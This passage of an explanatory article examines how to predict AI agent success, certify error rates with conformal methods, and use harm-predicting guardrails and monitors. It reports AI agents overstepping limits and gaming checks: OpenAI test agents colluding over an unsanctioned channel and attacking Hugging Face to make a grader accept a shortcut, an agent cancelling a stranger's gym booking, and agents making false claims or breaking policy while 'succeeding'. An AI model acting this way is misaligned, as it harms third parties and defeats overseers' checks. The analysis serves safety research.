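Token probabilities show a similar pattern. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) used a separate Qwen model to calculate the probability of each of an agent's actions, and found that the last action's probability was more consistently informative than that of the first action or the least probable one. In *GRUET* (2026), uncertainty was higher in failed coding runs than in successful ones, especially in the first tenth and last quarter of the run. Averaging over the whole run would dilute these signals. But these comparisons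 pool different tasks, so the early difference in particular could come from task difficulty.

### Which decisions need which prediction

Knowing a task's difficulty is enough to decide whether to give it to an agent, which model to use or how much money to spend on it. If the flight agent usually fails at restricted refunds, the airline can send those requests to a clerk without predicting the outcome of any particular run. Deciding whether to stop a run, restart it or prefer it to another run of the same task requires information about that run.

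Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared ways of choosing which tasks to attempt by replaying recorded runs under a token limit and counting the tasks solved. With two million tokens, Qwen solved 53 of its 500 tasks when they were taken in turn. It solved 162 when tasks were chosen by their estimated chance of success per token, with estimates initially based on Laguna's results on the same tasks. A policy that used Qwen's true success rates solved 173. The estimates transferred well because largely the same tasks were hard for both models.

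Stopping runs early didn't help. On 250 of Laguna's tasks, using a monitor that could abort a run after five turns led to 17 to 49 fewer solved tasks than choosing tasks by difficulty. Combining the two made no clear difference compared with choosing by difficulty alone. In simulations, a monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.93 to be worth adding when five million tokens were available, and 0.84 when ten million were. The real early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

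These thresholds depend on the aim of solving as many different tasks as possible. That aim wouldn't suit an airline, which can't ignore a customer because someone else's request is easier. The policies also used each task's average token use, taken from the full records, which an operator wouldn't have for new tasks. Stopping runs can save money if the monitor waits before raising alarms. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, which raises no alarms in the first 20 steps and also tracks progress on software tests, cut token use by 15% to 20% while wrongly stopping one in twenty of the runs that would have succeeded.

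Hathidara's results show that better predictions don't always improve a decision. Attempting only the half of the ALFWorld tasks where the agent's early confidence was highest raised the success rate from 20% to about 36%, but the untrained agent's confidence worked just as well for choosing tasks as the trained agent's.

Deciding whether to intervene in a run in progress takes more than an accurate probability of failure. Lin and colleagues compare the expected results of intervening and of letting the agent continue. Two flight-booking runs might each have a 40% chance of failing, but pausing is much more useful when the agent is about to cancel the customer's only ticket than when it is about to search for seats.

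## What statistical guarantees cover

Even with a good predictor, the airline must decide how high a score has to be before a run skips human review. It can choose this threshold using labelled runs the predictor was not trained on. If the airline does this correctly, the error rate for future runs has a proven limit, even if the scores are inaccurate as probabilities. The proof assumes that future runs resemble the labelled ones.

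### From a score to a bounded error rate

Suppose the airline sets aside 300 runs with known outcomes, called a calibration set. Runs that score above the threshold pass, and a person reviews the rest. An error is a failed run that passes. Lowering the threshold can only add errors, so the airline starts high and lowers it as far as it can while

(1 + errors in the calibration set) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

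where n is the number of calibration runs and α is the highest acceptable error rate. This rule is called conformal risk control. It belongs to conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any score into a decision rule with a guarantee for new cases. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) works through the case of n = 300 and α = 6.5%. The threshold may let through up to 18 errors, because 19/301 is about 6.3% and 20/301 would be over the limit.

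*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument for why this works. The 300 calibration runs and the next run make 301 runs. At most 18 of the calibration runs are errors, so if the next run is also an error, it is one of at most 19. If nothing sets the next run apart from the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 301, so the chance that it is one of those 19 is at most 19/301.

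The condition that nothing sets the new run apart is called exchangeability. It holds when the same agent handles requests drawn at random from the same stream. It applies only to complete runs, as *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) also notes, so the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. This avoids the problem of combining confidence across steps.

The guarantee holds even with a bad predictor, but the rule is less useful because it passes fewer runs. In the earlier example of 1,000 flight runs, the judge passed 780 runs, including 60 failures. With random scores, the rule could pass only 300 runs before letting through about 60 failures. A predictor with a higher AUROC doesn't always pass more runs at a given error limit. Cheung and colleagues found a similar result when they used five kinds of score to decide how much of a written solution to keep before the first suspicious step.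 At the same 5% error limit, a score with a higher AUROC sometimes kept less of the solution. An operator should therefore compare predictors by how many runs they pass at the error limit it plans to use.

### Learn-then-Test

The 6.3% limit is an average over all the calibration sets that the airline might have drawn. With an unlucky set, the chosen threshold could have a true error rate of 8%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, offer a stronger guarantee. If R(λ) is the true error rate at the chosen threshold λ, then

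P(R(λ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky calibration set, often 10%.

The operator first lists some candidate thresholds. For each one, it calculates a p-value, which measures how surprising the calibration results would be if the true error rate were above α. If k of the n runs are errors, the p-value is the chance that a binomial variable with n trials and probability α is k or less. The operator keeps only thresholds with small enough p-values.

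With 300 runs, α = 6.5% and δ = 10%, a single threshold qualifies if it lets through at most 13 errors, instead of 18. If the airline tests ten thresholds, one of them may qualify by luck. The simplest correction divides δ by ten, which lowers the limit to 9 errors. The airline can keep the limit at 13 by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, usually from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first that fails.

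Learn-then-Test can also limit the share of passed runs that failed, which is often what an operator most wants to know. The simpler rule above can't do this, because lowering the threshold may raise or lower that share. For a 10% limit with ten thresholds and δ = 10%, *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* calculates that the operator needs at least 44 passed runs with no failures.

Neither guarantee applies separately to each type of request. If 80% of requests are seat changes with a 1% error rate and 20% are restricted refunds with a 21% error rate, the overall error rate is 5%. Cheung and colleagues found that error rates tended to be higher for the longest solutions and the harder problems. The airline could calibrate each type separately if it defines the types in advance and has enough labelled runs of each.

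### Stopping failing runs early

An operator who stops runs early needs to limit a different error, which is stopping runs that would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues designed a system that aims to keep a chosen share of successful runs while stopping as many failing ones as possible. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe predicts the risk of failure from the agent's activations, and the system stops the run if that risk is above the round's threshold.

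The tests covered three small models on WebShop and on TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, with 800 runs for each combination. The probes became useful at different times. In TextCraft, the AUROC after one round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B was 0.59 after one round, 0.90 after three and above 0.92 later. The Llama probe was close to chance there for the first two rounds. Predictors that used only token probabilities, error messages and similar signals were barely better than chance after one round. They became informative around the third or fourth round, when over a third of runs had ended.

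The thresholds are hard to set because a successful run has to pass all six checks. Two checks that each keep 98% of successful runs will together keep 98% if they stop the same successful runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues tried 46,656 combinations of thresholds for the six rounds. They chose the one that saved the most tokens while keeping the share of successes at least two percentage points above the target on a separate set of tasks. The table shows the share of generated tokens saved, averaged over 20 random splits of the tasks.

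| Environment and model | Best single check, keeping 90% of successes | Six checks, keeping 90% | Six checks, keeping 95% | Six checks, keeping 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40% | 60% | 45% | 32% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22% | 35% | 17% | 7% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 30% | 47% | 27% | 15% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19% | 36% | 21% | 11% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 3% | 25% | 14% | 12% |
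| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8% | 55% | 42% | 26% |

Checking six times saved more than checking once in every case, and the advantage was largest where the signal arrived late. On average, the share of successes kept was within 2.4 percentage points of its target. The savings don't account for the compute needed to read the activations.

These savings have no formal guarantee, because the best of 46,656 combinations may have done best partly by luck. In a separate TextCraft test with a 97% target, the system kept too few successes in 3 of 20 splits, and in 10 of 20 without the two-point margin. To get a guarantee, an operator has to freeze the chosen system and test it on new successful runs. Even if the system keeps all n of them, the highest rate the operator can certify with 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/n). That is 97.4% with 114 successes. Certifying 98% takes 149 successes, and certifying 99%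 takes 299. An agent that succeeds a fifth of the time would need about 1,500 runs to produce 299 successes.

The system is meant to do almost nothing when it has little to learn from, and it did so in ALFWorld. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 runs there, and the checks saved 2% to 4% of tokens.

A system can limit the overall share of lost successes and still lose every success on one type of task. In the earlier example, 90 of 100 seat changes and 10 of 100 restricted refunds succeed. A system that stopped every refund request would halve the number of runs and keep 90 of the 100 successes, meeting a 90% target, but no customer would get a restricted refund. Testing on unseen tasks, as Ruan and colleagues did, doesn't rule this out, because a probe can still recognise a hard task.

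### Certifying alarms for robots

In the preprint *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) limit false alarms and missed failures at the same time. They study robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small recurrent network computes a score from the model's activations and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

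The method uses Learn-then-Test to choose an alarm threshold that meets two targets with 90% confidence. The share of successful runs with an alarm must be at most α, and the share of failed runs with an alarm before or at the moment of failure must be at least β. If no threshold meets both targets, the method doesn't return one.

The main test consisted of 14 trials on LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark. Each trial withheld some tasks from training and calibration, and calibrated on 158 to 209 labelled runs. For each false alarm limit, the table gives the highest early detection target that at least half of the trials could certify. The last two columns cover only the certified trials and show how often their rates on unseen tasks met the targets.

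| False alarm limit | Early detection target | Trials certified | False alarm limit held on unseen tasks | Early detection target held on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% |

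On new runs of familiar tasks, both targets held in every certified trial. On unseen tasks, the false alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of certified trials. The theorem doesn't cover these tasks, because they were deliberately different from the calibration tasks. The percentages are rough, since each comes from at most ten certified trials and some trials shared unseen tasks.

The perfect record on familiar tasks is partly due to caution. With a 20% limit, the average false alarm rate was 10% on familiar tasks, so it could rise to 16% on unseen ones and still be under the limit. Podolinsky and colleagues also tested a standard conformal threshold that controls only false alarms. At limits from 15% to 50%, it stayed within the limit in 57% to 71% of trials on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on unseen ones. The standard method limits the average rate, not the rate in each trial, so exceeding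 the limit in some trials on familiar tasks doesn't necessarily mean it failed. With a 20% limit, its average on familiar tasks was 19%.

The certified rates are also modest. An alarm that went off at random in 15% of runs would meet both targets in the 15% row. A stronger pair of targets does say something about what an alarm means. If π is the share of runs that fail, the earlier formula for precision gives

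P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

About 58% of the LIBERO-X runs failed, so the targets in the 20% row guarantee that at least 71% of alarms are real. If only 20% of runs failed, the same targets would guarantee 30%.

Podolinsky and colleagues also tested the alarm on a real robot arm, but each calibration set had only 12 to 14 successful runs. That was too few to certify any pair of targets in at least half of the trials.

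### What imperfect labels do

A Gemini model labeled when each failure began in the robot videos, so the early detection guarantee holds relative to those labeled times. More generally, Cheung and colleagues point out that calibration controls agreement with the labels, which may be wrong.

One can calculate how much this matters. If a run passes but truly failed, its label is either "failed" or "successful". Therefore

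P(passed and truly failed) = P(passed, truly failed, labelled failed) + P(passed, truly failed, labelled successful)

≤ P(passed and labelled failed) + P(labelled successful and truly failed).

Calibration limits the first term of the last line, and the second depends only on the labels. If the limits are 2% and 5%, up to 7% of all runs could pass despite having failed. Among passed runs, the share could be as high as 10% if the airline passes 70% of runs, and 20% if it passes 35%. A stricter threshold lowers only the first term, so the bound cannot fall below 5%.

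The worst case occurs if the predictor passes every failure that the labels miss. If it passed only 30% of them, the total would be at most 2% + 1.5%, or 3.5%. But the worst case is plausible, because a confident false claim can mislead both the labeller and the predictor, especially if the predictor learned from similar labels.

Random label errors tend to do less harm than systematic ones. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a test of a method that updates its rule as new verdicts arrive. When up to 20% of the verdicts were flipped at random, the error rate among accepted answers stayed below its 30% limit, but the share of cases the system acted on fell from 60% to 35%. Random errors make a predictor look worse than it is, so calibration becomes more cautious, whereas systematic errors can make it look better. In both cases, the guarantee covers only the verdicts the system receives.

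The airline has to estimate the 5% by checking a random sample of runs labelled successful, so this limit is uncertain too. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds up errors in a similar way. Its system has several models debate a question, then either acts on the answer or defers to a person. The limit on wrong actions is the sum of allowances for an unlucky calibration set, the remaining chance of a wrong answer, and information lost in summarising the debate. If one of the method's two main assumptions might fail, the limit also includes the probability of that failure.

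### Ruling out rare failures

An operator may want to show that serious failures almost never happen. Suppose it audits n independent runs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Ruan and colleagues' certificate uses the same formula, with lost successes in place of failures.

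| Audited runs with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | About 5% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

At five minutes per run, auditing 300,000 runs would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. If the audit found one failure, the operator would need about 474,000 runs to establish the same limit. The runs must also be independent. The operator could learn much less from ten attempts at each of 30,000 requests than from 300,000 different requests, because attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together.

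A better predictor doesn't remove this requirement, because the formula doesn't include the predictor's quality. The operator could get a tighter limit only by making a further assumption, such as that seriously harmful failures are a known fraction of more common ones.

### Retrying until a judge approves

A limit that holds for single runs may not hold for a system that makes several attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and a judge passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures. On a single attempt, the chance that the agent succeeds and the judge passes it is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%, and the chance that the agent fails and the judge still passes it is 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%. An operator could therefore correctly certify that the judge passes a failure in fewer than 10% of runs.

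Now suppose the agent retries until the judge passes an attempt. Only 4.5 / (4.5 + 9.5), or about 32%, of the accepted results are real. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a general formula for the chance of ending with a real success after up to N attempts:

S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

Here a is the chance that an attempt both succeeds and passes (4.5%), and s is the chance that it passes, whether or not it succeeds (14%). The formula assumes that attempts at a task are independent.

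| Attempts allowed | Requests with a real success accepted | Requests with a failure accepted | Requests with nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86% |
| 3 | 12% | 25% | 64% |
| 10 | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Unlimited | 32% | 68% | 0% |

At a 5% base rate, the judge's precision is 32%, so more attempts produce more than two false successes for every real one. According to *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), the share of accepted results that are wrong doesn't formally depend on the number of attempts. To certify a system that retries, the operator has to treat the whole sequence of attempts as one run and calibrate on the final result.

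The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes every request is equally hard. In Iyengar's data, a Llama model solved maths problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. If the flight agent can't complete a refund, every result the judge accepts for it will be a false pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same effect in programming. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false passes become more likely on the remaining ones. If false passes are harmful, further attempts can do more harm than good.

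Adding judges doesn't always help. In one set of maths problems that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote improves precision only if it raises the pass rate of right answers by a larger factor than the pass rate of wrong ones. It lowered precision on those problems, but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

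### Agents that change

Exchangeability can fail even if the agent and the predictor don't change. The flight judge passes 30% of failures, so when 20% of runs fail, passed failures make up 6% of all runs. If a storm brings in harder requests and 40% of runs fail, that share rises to 12%, assuming the judge still passes 30% of failures. A limit on the judge's false pass rate would still hold if the new failures resembled the old ones, but a limit on passed failures as a share of all runs would not.

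Changing the agent can change the false pass rate. A new model may make different mistakes or describe the same mistakes more convincingly. Iyengar found that verifiers passed a larger share of wrong answers from more capable models on three sets of programming problems. An upgrade can therefore raise the success rate while making the remaining failures harder to catch. Cheung and colleagues recommend recalibrating after changes to the tasks, prompts, model, scoring method or labelling rules.

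Training an agent against the predictor is more damaging, because it favours runs that get high scores. Suppose 80% of the flight agent's runs succeed, 15% fail in an obvious way and 5% end with a convincing false claim. A judge passes 90% of the successes, 10% of the obvious failures and 95% of the runs with convincing false claims. Developers then repeatedly train the agent to imitate the runs that passed. In a simple model where each type of run becomes more or less common in proportion to its pass rate, the results would be as follows.

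| Training rounds | Runs that the judge passes | Runs that succeed | Runs that pass but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 80% | 6% |
| 2 | 90% | 93% | 6% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 9% |
| 20 | 91% | 84% | 15% |

At first, training mostly removes obvious failures and the agent improves. Then convincing failures slowly replace real successes because the judge passes them slightly more often. The pass rate barely changes between rounds 2 and 20, so it doesn't reveal this shift. Real training is more complicated, but *NOVA* (2026) describes a similar process in AI systems that generate and check new ideas. False results that pass the check influence what the system generates next, so the same errors can recur and grow.

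Choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts causes a milder form of the same problem. It needs no training, but the chosen runs come from the top of the score range, where the predictor may be more or less reliable than usual. A threshold calibrated on ordinary runs therefore doesn't limit errors among the chosen ones.

Recalibration means labelling a new sample of runs from the current agent and choosing the threshold again. If the sample is representative and the agent then stays the same, the guarantee applies again. The sample must include runs that passed without review. If the airline calibrates only on runs its staff reviewed, it will miss any failures in the runs they didn't.

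Recalibration doesn't restore the predictor's ability to distinguish successes from failures. If a new agent's failures look like its successes, a valid threshold will pass very few runs, or none. Ruan and colleagues therefore advise retraining the probes as well as resetting the thresholds when conditions change. Podolinsky and colleagues retrained their robot probe in about seven seconds and recalibrated it in just over a millisecond, but collecting reliable labels takes longer. For the airline, finding out whether refunds have arrived could take a week or two. If the developers update the agent every few days, each guarantee will be out of date before the airline has the labels to establish it.

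## Whether success predictions can serve as safety checks

A limit on undetected failures doesn't cover harm done by runs that succeed. An operator with a good success predictor may still want to use it as a safety check, and let the agent act without review whenever its chance of success looks high. This is reasonable if four things are true:

1. The predictor is accurate.
2. The goal it scores is the one the agent is pursuing.
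3. That goal is acceptable.
4. Achieving an acceptable goal causes no unacceptable harm.

In practice, success and harm occur in every combination.

| | No harm done | Harm done |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal achieved** | The flight agent books the Friday seat and the refund arrives | An agent moves its user up a waiting list by cancelling a stranger's place |
| **Goal not achieved** | A fraudster asks an agent for other customers' card numbers, and the agent can't get them | A simulated household agent pours water beside a live power strip and still fails its task |

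The waiting list case comes from an ABC News report that Lu and Bengio (2026) recount in *AI Safety*. An Australian asked his agent whether it could move him up from fourth place in the queue for a gym class. The agent found that it could cancel other people's reservations through the booking system, and it removed the person at the front. The user, now third, hadn't asked for this and told the agent to reverse it, but the agent couldn't restore the reservation.

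Suppose 800 of 1,000 flight runs succeed, and 24 of the successes and 40 of the 200 failures harm someone. Using a perfect success predictor to stop every failure would cut the number of harmful runs from 64 to 24. But 3% of the remaining runs would still be harmful, and improving the predictor could not lower that figure. With requests like the fraudster's, failure is the safe outcome, so the same policy would let through the runs that the operator should stop.

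### Accuracy and the agent's goal

The best argument for relying on a predictor's accuracy is that an operator can measure it and limit the share of failures that get past the predictor. This works for common failures, but serious harm is often too rare for an audit of practical size to rule out. A predictor can also have an excellent record on handling ordinary refunds without ever being tested on a run in which the agent does something dangerous.

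In routine work, agents usually pursue the task the user gave them, so that task is a fair substitute for their intended goal. Operators have little choice but to use it, because inferring an agent's goal from a single trace is unreliable. The substitute failed badly in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

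The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI to prepare it. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

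Each agent was supposed to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret code as proof. According to Lu and Bengio's summary of the two investigations, the agents found a way to work out the codes without doing the exercise. The automated grader checked only whether the code was right, but the agents believed it would also inspect their activity records and reject codes obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked and to make their results look legitimate.

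About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel they weren't supposed to have, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the agents had their shortcut within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

A predictor of whether the submitted codes would pass the test could have correctly given these runs high scores. Predicting whether the agents would achieve their own goal, which was to make cheating look legitimate, wouldn't have helped either, because no score would have been a reason to let them continue. The agents' written reasoning was more useful evidence. Before the attack, one agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote: "Peers doing it. We should continue."

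These were tests of hacking ability, so the agents had more skill and opportunity to do this kind of damage than most agents would. The case is strong evidence that a run can pass its test and still cause serious harm, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

### Whether the goal is acceptable

An operator has some control over an agent's goals. For example, an airline can give its agent tools only for booking, changing and refunding flights, screen incoming requests, and train the agent to refuse harmful ones. The fewer things an agent can do, the safer it is to assume that its goal is acceptable. This assumption is less safe for a general-purpose agent whose users can ask for anything.

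A harmful aim can also arise during a run that began with an acceptable one. OpenAI didn't ask its agents to attack another company, and the gym user didn't ask his agent to remove anyone. Screening the gym user's original request would have found nothing wrong.

Sometimes an agent should give up on its task. Lu and Bengio describe three incidents in which Anthropic's models, during hacking exercises, gained access to real organisations' systems because of a configuration error. An older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Stopping presumably meant failing the exercise, so a success predictor would have scored the newer model's run lower. If developers used that predictor to select training data, they would teach later agents not to stop.

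### Successes that break the rules

An agent can do harm while achieving an acceptable goal. The flight agent's customer wants the Friday seat and the refund, and nobody else loses anything if the customer gets them. But the agent may have broken rules that protect the customer or the airline to get them.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often such corrupt successes occur on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. A judge built on GPT-5 checked six things:

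- whether the agent's actions followed the company's policy
- whether it described that policy correctly
- whether it had done what it claimed to have done
- whether it reported data such as prices accurately
- whether it respected the customer's wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

A single violation was enough to make a success corrupt.

| Domain and agent | Runs that succeeded | Runs that succeeded without a violation | Share of successes that were corrupt |
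|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral beat Kimi on ordinary success but did worse once violations counted. Each agent tried every task four times, and none completed more than 24% of tasks in all four attempts without any violations.

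The researchers reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain by hand and confirmed 94% to 95% of them. They seem to have checked only violations that the judge reported, so the judge may have missed others.

These percentages don't measure harm, however, because misquoting a rule counts as much as making a forbidden refund. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Actions that broke policy made up between 24% and 35% of the violations in the airline domain. Many of the others were false statements, such as invented flight details or rules. Some of these could cost a customer money, while others probably made no difference.

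The share of successful runs found to contain violations also depends on how many rules are checked. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, violated the required procedure at least once. Huang and colleagues checked only five rules and found violations in a much smaller share of successful runs. *CXBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, scores compliance with procedure separately from the outcome.

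Advani points out that corrupt successes and false successes don't overlap, because corrupt successes reach the required end state and false successes don't. A detector trained to tell false successes from real ones therefore learns to treat corrupt successes as real.

An operator could add conditions to the goal, such as "refund the fare difference without breaking a rule or harming anyone", so that achieving it would be harmless by definition. But the predictor would then have to recognise harm, a different skill that Lù and colleagues' small judge lacked.

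### Predicting harm before an action

Several recent systems predict harm directly and warn about or block dangerous actions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with four agent models in two simulated environments. One contains digital workflows, such as filing a compliance report, that have rules about access and private data. The other contains household tasks with physical hazards.

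The household results show that task success can be a poor indicator of safety. Without a guardrail, the agents completed 78% to 99% of the tasks, but only 20% to 28% of runs were confirmed as both successful and safe. Excluding runs with unresolved safety checks raises the latter range only to 23% to 34%.

The researchers compared three settings. In the first, the agent received no predictions. In the second, it could ask a predictor about a proposed action and was free to ignore the answer. In the third, the predictor checked eligible actions, and the system blocked those rated too risky until the agent proposed something else. The predictor was normally the same language model as the agent. The table compares the first and third settings.

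| Agent | Workflow safety score | Workflow completion score | Household runs confirmed safe and successful | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% | 77.6% → 77.6% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% | 96.2% → 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% | 98.7% → 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% | 97.5% → 94.0% |

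In the workflows, the enforced check improved safety for all four agents, though GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less work. In the household, it clearly helped only Gemini. The check used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without predictions in the workflows and 3.2 times as many in the household. Optional advice did little, changing the workflow safety score by between −3.4 and +2.6 points.

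In the workflows, agents asked for a prediction in 25% to 47% of runs, and after receiving it they proposed a different action in 88% to 95% of recorded cases. Yet the rate at which unsafe actions became safe was only 0% to 20%. Part of this gap may exist because some actions were already safe and because agents sometimes changed their plans for reasons unrelated to the prediction.

The forecasts were also often poor. Because most actions were safe, predictors could be accurate overall and still miss many of the dangerous ones. Several models got much worse at spotting risks beyond the current action.

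Agents also used forecasts as reassurance. In one case, an agent drafted a compliance report before asking for a prediction. The predictor found no risk and the agent filed the report, but the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

A correct warning can also fail to prevent an unsafe action. In the household case in the table of outcomes, the predictor first blocked the agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and recommended switching off the strip, which the simulation didn't allow. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the system let the action through. The run failed both its safety check and its task.

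Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents used the content of the predictions by replacing the explanations with unrelated text. Qwen's workflow safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The system could still block actions because it kept the predictor's original judgement of whether the action was risky. This suggests that much of the safety benefit came from blocking actions and little from the explanations.

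When the researchers reversed the risk judgements as well, the safety score was 90.1 but the completion score was only 13.7, probably because an agent that can do almost nothing breaks few rules. Any safety score should therefore be reported with a measure of completed work.

In a final test, the researchers replaced the forecast with the observed result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment. Gemini's safety score was 82.4 with this change, compared with 72.2 with the ordinary check, and completion didn't fall. The change didn't help Qwen or GLM. Access to an action's immediate result is only part of what an agent needs to stay safe over a whole run.

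Better forecasts can still help prevent unsafe actions. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested planners that reject actions with unsafe predicted consequences in small artificial systems, without language models. Violation rates were scaled so that a planner that knows the system's rules scores 0 and one that ignores the effects of its actions scores 1. The main model scored 0.25 in systems with 10 variables and 0.41 in those with 20, compared with 0.31 and 0.53 for the best competitors. In the smaller systems, the main model had identified every causal link, but planning with it still led to considerably more violations than knowing the rules.

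### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A harm predictor might also have aims of its own and underestimate the danger of actions that serve them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called Scientist AI to prevent this. The predictor only estimates probabilities, and separate software decides what to do with them.

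Let H be a harm that the designers have specified, and let Q be the predictor's estimate. In its general form, the guardrail blocks an action if

logit Q(H | act) − logit Q(H | abstain) ≥ α,

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is a chosen threshold. Suppose cancelling a ticket now would raise the chance of stranding the customer from 1% to 3%. The difference is about 1.1, so a guardrail with α = 1 would block the cancellation.

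The rule works even if no one knows what the agent is trying to achieve. It can block the fraudster's request and a careless cancellation for the same reason, so it is a better basis for a safety check than a success score.

The design relies on how the predictor is trained. The training data separate facts from claims, so a company's statement that its product is safe is recorded only as something the company said, and the predictor has to estimate whether it is true. Training rewards agreement with the evidence and never uses the real-world effects of a prediction. The predictor can therefore learn what manipulation leads to without being rewarded for manipulating people.

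Bengio and colleagues then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised predictors with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

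The proof is short, but showing that R and C are small is hard. The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The result of that calculation depends mainly on the assumption that errors are independent. If 1% of predictors failed to recognise a particular form of manipulation, and that failure caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues present the number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that nobody can currently calculate R or C directly. Tests could show that R is too large but couldn't prove that it is small enough.

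Another worry is that any capable system trained to be accurate might learn to steer the world towards outcomes that are easy to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that training wouldn't reward this, because it uses a fixed dataset. Under this approach, developers can train a new predictor on later observations, but can't choose between versions based on what happened after release. This removes a direct incentive to steer outcomes, but the argument still assumes that training doesn't favour dangerous predictors by accident.

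A predictor's answers might also differ from what it has learned. The design requires the predictor to reason through written statements, each with a probability that contributes to the answer, so a misleading explanation should reduce accuracy. The researchers accept that this is only a partial solution, because some of what the predictor has learned may never appear in words.

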